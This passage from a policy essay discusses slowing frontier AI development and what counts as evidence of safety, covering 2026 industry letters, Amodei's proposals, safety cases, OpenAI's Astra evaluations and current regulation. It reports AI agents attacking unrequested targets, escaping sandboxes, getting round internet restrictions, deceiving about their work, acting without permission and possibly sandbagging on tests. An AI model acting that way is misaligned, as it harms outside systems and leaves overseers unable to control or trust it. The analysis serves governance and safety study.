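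Some safety researchers doubt that the tests can be good enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that reviewing models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose later. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They are right that a clean result from a weak test should not count as permission. Their argument also implies that results will usually be inconclusive, which makes it more important to decide whether developers may proceed when they are.

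### Slowing the pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included senior executives. Two days later, the letter had 1,273 signers, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The signers wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results.

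The signers asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause, and that they disagree among themselves about much else. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary could still sign, because the tools would take time to build and little would be lost if nobody used them.

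Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The breach injured nobody, but he argued that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

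Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say "what would you do with the extra time". Models then could not act coherently for long or deceive people much, so researchers could not have learned much about those problems. He believes researchers can now, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example of a laboratory that could gain 100 or lose 1,000, waiting was worthwhile only if it had more than a 10% chance of detecting or preventing the harm. Amodei is in effect claiming that this chance used to be tiny and is now large.

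That claim is reasonable, but as a general rule it could let a company postpone caution indefinitely, because next year's models will be still more informative than this year's. A slowdown has to come before the models are dangerous enough to cause the disaster, and nobody knows exactly when that is.

In November Amodei proposed legislation, while still opposing a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would take the lead, and his belief that companies can build AI safely. His plan would require companies to assess the risks of training a model as well as of selling it, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could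 also block training or use when a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

This last rule would reverse the burden of proof for part of the work. A developer could proceed freely below the limit but would have to show that its safeguards had kept up before going above it. The split is similar to the one that suits other research, except that the model's measured ability, rather than a critic's evidence, would shift the burden to the developer. How strict the rule was would depend on where the limit lay and how convincing the safeguards had to be.

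Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to help build later ones. Suppose a company produces such a model every 120 days and cannot begin the next until the wait is over. Its cycle would then take 180 to 210 days, which is 50% to 75% longer. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models. The 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try on its own would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

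Critics thought this was too little. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said that nothing in the plan would keep AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but accused Anthropic of lobbying for a much weaker bill. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted a better argument that Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, and that it would notice if it could not. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it concluded that it could not do so safely. That leaves the company that has to prove safety to judge its own proof, a conflict of interest similar to the one Brookhaven's director had when he chose the reviewers for his own collider.

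### What if others do not slow down?

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two companies would each gain 8 if both went slowly and 4 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 10 and the other 1. Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 4 each instead of 8.

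This is a good argument against relying on one company's restraint, but not against a rule that binds both. With a large enough penalty for racing, each company would do better by going slowly, whatever the other did. The July signers cited rivalry as a reason to ask governments for help. So did the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws, whose September letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), describes coordination as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

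A common rule works only if someone can check whether companies follow it. Amodei therefore wants every frontier company to host outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this, but thezvi reports that evaluators are not getting the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Rivalry between states is the harder case, since no government can fine both the United States and China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips, to give American companies enough of a lead to be careful,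 while also seeking an agreement with China. These two aims may conflict, because a government is less likely to accept limits from a rival that is trying to hold it back.

The strength of the objection depends on how long the lead and the delay are. If American companies are six months ahead, two waits of 90 days could use up the whole lead, unless China slowed too. A single wait would not, and neither would a requirement to run tests alongside other work. So rivalry is a strong objection to a long national halt, but a weak one to requiring most of the evidence that developers might have to produce. The objection also assumes that the winner could control what it had built. If nobody could, it would matter much less which country built it first.

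### How far Berg's argument applies

Supporters of a pause often cite the scientists who deferred some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Paul Berg's argument for deferring them depended on a plausible mechanism of harm, a lack of data, products that could spread, and limited losses from delay. It also helped that there were few such experiments and that the people able to do them agreed to wait.

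There is more evidence for the early steps toward harm with AI than there was with recombinant DNA. Berg could only guess how an altered bacterium might cause cancer in people, whereas AI agents have already broken out of their isolation and attacked outside computers. It is still conjecture that they would go on to resist people's attempts to stop them and do irreparable damage.

The gap in evidence about AI differs from the one in 1974, when hardly anyone had looked for harm. Companies and governments now test AI models constantly, but their methods may miss important harms. Biologists could also keep studying the same organism, so what they learned about *E. coli* K-12 over several years still applied to the next experiment. A reassuring result about one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later.

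Both a bacterium and an AI model can multiply, but a gut bacterium needs only a host, while a large model needs powerful computers, which limits where it can run. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them perfectly and nobody can recall them. The premise about spread therefore fits published or stolen models well, but it fits a model on a company's own guarded machines less well, unless the model can break out or copy itself elsewhere.

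The comparison is weakest on the harm caused by delay. Berg and his colleagues put off a few experiments until a meeting seven months later. Slowing frontier AI development could delay progress in medicine, which Amodei expects AI to transform within a decade. Suppose a one-year slowdown led to a million deaths by delaying treatments. If the feared disaster would kill all eight billion people, the slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If the disaster would kill ten million, the slowdown would have to lower the chance by more than 10 points. The risk of extinction therefore justifies a long delay much more easily than the risk of a smaller disaster does, although extinction has the least evidence behind it.

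It would help if the delay could be as narrow as Berg's. His group could identify the experiments to defer from their ingredients, before anyone had done them. A delay limited to superintelligence would be harder to apply, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they may not know that they are about to build it. A workable rule would need a warning sign well below superintelligence, and would therefore delay some harmless models too. Developers do have something like the safer experiment that Robert Pollack suggested to Berg, since they can study misalignment in their existing models before they train more capable ones.

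Agreement was also easier to reach in 1974. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and the National Institutes of Health could make the Asilomar rules a condition of funding. The signers of the 2026 letter included people who help decide what their companies build, among them Amodei, according to The Decoder. But they asked for the means to slow down and did not promise to defer any work. Executives also have investors and rivals to consider, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his second essay. In 2004 Berg wrote that economic self-interest often complicated the newer controversies in science, and he expected a conference like Asilomar to end in acrimony if it tried to settle them.

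He doubts the method more than the reasons for caution. If companies with so much to lose cannot be expected to restrain themselves, a legislature has to decide what they must show and who will judge it. The US Congress has not passed such a law, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change when the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

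## What would count as evidence of safety in AI, and who must now supply it?

A legislature that wants AI developers to show that a model is safe has to say what form their evidence should take. Other dangerous industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases spread after a series of accidents made people doubt that design rules were enough, since a company could follow every rule about pipe thickness without considering what would happen if two pipes burst at once.

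*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts that the developer supplies: a claim about how safe the system is, the conditions under which the claim holds, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion, but only has to show that the system is safe enough, which doesn't require certainty. In the nuclear industry, a regulator must approve the safety case before a company gets a licence to build or operate a plant.

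As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues suggest a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance that a model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. No developer could demonstrate this from a clean record, which by the rule of three would have to cover about 30 million years of use without such an event. A developer therefore has to infer the risk of a disaster that nobody can test directly from tests that take a few weeks.

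### "This model cannot do it"

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-protected computer system without human help. The argument might have five steps:

1. To break in, the model would have to find an unknown flaw and write a program that exploits it.
2. The developer's tests are no harder than doing this in a real system.
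3. The testers got the best performance from the model that anyone could.
4. The model failed every test.
5. Nobody will be able to improve the model enough to change this while it is in use.

Each step can fail. The first may overlook an easier route, since a model that steals a password does not need an unknown flaw. The tests may be harder than some real systems, or the testers may have used the model badly. A model that recognises a test may also do worse on purpose.

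The fourth step can mislead even when the tests are good, because a model that fails every attempt may still be able to succeed. If the model fails 3,000 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The fifth step depends on how long the claim has to hold. In their example, Buhl and colleagues add a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and require a new safety case once the model has used up that margin.

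If each of the five steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 77% chance of being sound. A mistake in any step means the developer has not shown that the model is safe, though the model may not be dangerous. Disproving the safety claim is much easier, since a single successful break-in is enough.

### Borrowing from nuclear engineers

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the discipline behind it. They mainly object that most AI safety cases concern only the decision to release a model. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes that it is safe to deploy. They write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A proper safety case begins with the design and continues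 until the system goes out of use.

They also found a published example that cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A reader of such a case can see that the model did badly on some tests, but not why those tests cover the ways it could cause harm. Feakins and colleagues warn that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision.

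The Hugging Face breach supports the complaint about timing, because it happened during a test, before any safety case for release would have been due. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers can calculate how a wing will bend before they build it, while nobody can calculate from a training plan what a model will be able to do. A developer can take some precautions early, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, but must still rely on tests more than an aircraft maker does. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous models.

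Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. His worry is reasonable, because a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. A developer could reduce this problem by paying someone else to attack the argument.

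### Precaution in developers' own decisions

Developers sometimes act before they have conclusive evidence of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required them unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold, so the safeguards applied when that evidence was missing. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to prepare the safeguards while its newest model still did not require them. This probably made precaution easier, since the company did not have to delay the next release to build them.

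OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent system card* gives it a "High" rating in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protection. OpenAI later gave the same rating, for the same reason, to the reasoning model in GPT-5.

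Both companies still released their models, and a remedy this mild needs less evidence to justify it than a ban does. Suppose the safeguards cost 10 million euros and would halve the chance of a disaster that does 10 billion euros of damage. They are worth having if the original chance is above 0.2%. A company can reasonably think the chance is that high without being able to prove that its model is dangerous.

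Nobody knows whether the caution about biology was necessary. The randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, which used models from the same summer, was too small to settle the question. OpenAI got a much quicker answer about computer attacks. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

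OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development as well for models rated Critical, so the rating affects research as well as products. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, but in August OpenAI also had strong early test results, which is close to the evidence that a critic of other research should have to produce.

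### When the model can do it

Once Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause harm, so it had to argue that its safeguards would prevent misuse and that Astra would not attack anything on its own initiative.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The model's refusals therefore cannot be the whole safety case. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced abilities to a small group of testers.

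To study what Astra might do unprompted, OpenAI gave it some of the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face breach and added bait systems that it could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced one known problem, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because the company designed the test around an incident that had already happened.

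OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. Outside organisations were to help test the model, but OpenAI applied its own standard and decided whether Astra had met it.

### Pauses, and a pledge withdrawn

Stopping work hurts a developer more than adding safeguards does, especially if its rivals continue. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable given the competition, but it means that missing evidence of safety is least likely to stop Anthropic when the race is close, which is when companies have the strongest reasons to skimp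 on safety.

OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks. During limited use, the model had behaved badly in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI used this evidence to write new tests and add monitoring before it restored limited access.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used the two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while it studied smaller runs and gathered more evidence that its models behaved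 as intended.

The company also adopted a rule for serious security alerts. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a large amount, but a false alarm now delays an experiment only briefly, while a missed attack could reach systems outside the company.

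In September OpenAI paused more training after an agent got round its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It then cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. The model also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools when this might be unsafe.

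This decision was less precautionary than holding back the training run in August, because OpenAI had found actual faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. A company with no interest in precaution might still cancel an unreliable product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI held back the August run partly because it did not yet have enough evidence that the run would be safe.

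### A safety case for training

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* turned this approach into a general proposal that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

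*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes how the process would work. After the training team writes its case, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

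These guidelines address some of the criticism from safety engineers. They begin before release, and the dissenting report gives someone the job of looking for evidence against the team's conclusion. But they do not cover a model's whole life. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company.

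Thezvi welcomed the guidelines but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. He is right about this. If agents tried to escape 100 times and the sandbox stopped 99 of them, a company that counted only successful escapes would record one incident and miss most of the evidence about how its models behave.

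According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November, and a model had to pass a safety review before it could move from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

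The team that wants to train a model therefore mostly has to persuade its own colleagues. OpenAI's recent history gives outsiders a reason to want more. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a report based on messages seen by The New York Times, describes two employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach. They thought nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

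Vetoes may not solve this problem. If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time. But if all three are under pressure to meet the same release date, three vetoes may be little better than one.

### What the rules demand

A nuclear company has to convince a regulator that its plant is safe, whereas under the main rules on frontier AI, developers mostly assess risks and disclose what they find. The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of the most capable models can comply. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York has the RAISE Act. President Trump and six technology companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’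 AI development*, 2026).

| Rule | What it mainly asks for | Does it reach work before release? | Who judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assessment: test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Partly; a developer may have to notify the authorities during training | The company first, then the European Commission | Duties on the most capable models began in August 2025 |
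| EU code of practice | Assessment, with written reasons why the risks are acceptable | Partly; assessment starts during development | The company, often with outside evaluators; the Commission reviews | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure: publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report incidents | Partly; it covers some risks from internal use | The company; the state can seek penalties if it breaks the law | In force since January 2026 |
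| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure, much as in California | Partly, much as in California | The company, with a state office to oversee it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Audit: internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | It creates no legal duty at any stage | The company and its auditor | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

These laws mainly impose a burden of production. A developer in California that honestly publishes a worrying risk assessment does not need the state's permission to release the model. The EU's code comes closest to requiring a safety case, because companies that sign it promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, and they must explain why. But each company largely sets its own criteria.

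The rules are also weakest during research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties in California and the EU, applies the required risk assessments to released models. It applies them to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight. OpenAI (2026) added in May that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required. A company can drop such practices without breaking the law, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

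In June OpenAI asked the US Congress for a federal framework similar to SB 315, an Illinois measure on frontier AI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI wanted CAISI, a government centre, to test the most capable models but not to approve or block their release. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. Mandatory testing would give the public better evidence than companies' own reports. But the proposal left unclear what should happen if the tests suggested a model was too dangerous to release, so it did not settle who would lose if the results were alarming or inconclusive.

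OpenAI went further after Dario Amodei published his legislative proposals in November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed limit on ability. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. This would put the burden of persuasion on developers, but Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. That body might take on some of this work, but it would need considerable independence from the three companies to judge their safety cases convincingly.

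Someone would also have to measure how close a model was to a limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at attacking computers while its score hardly changed, and its developer would not have to show anything new. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.
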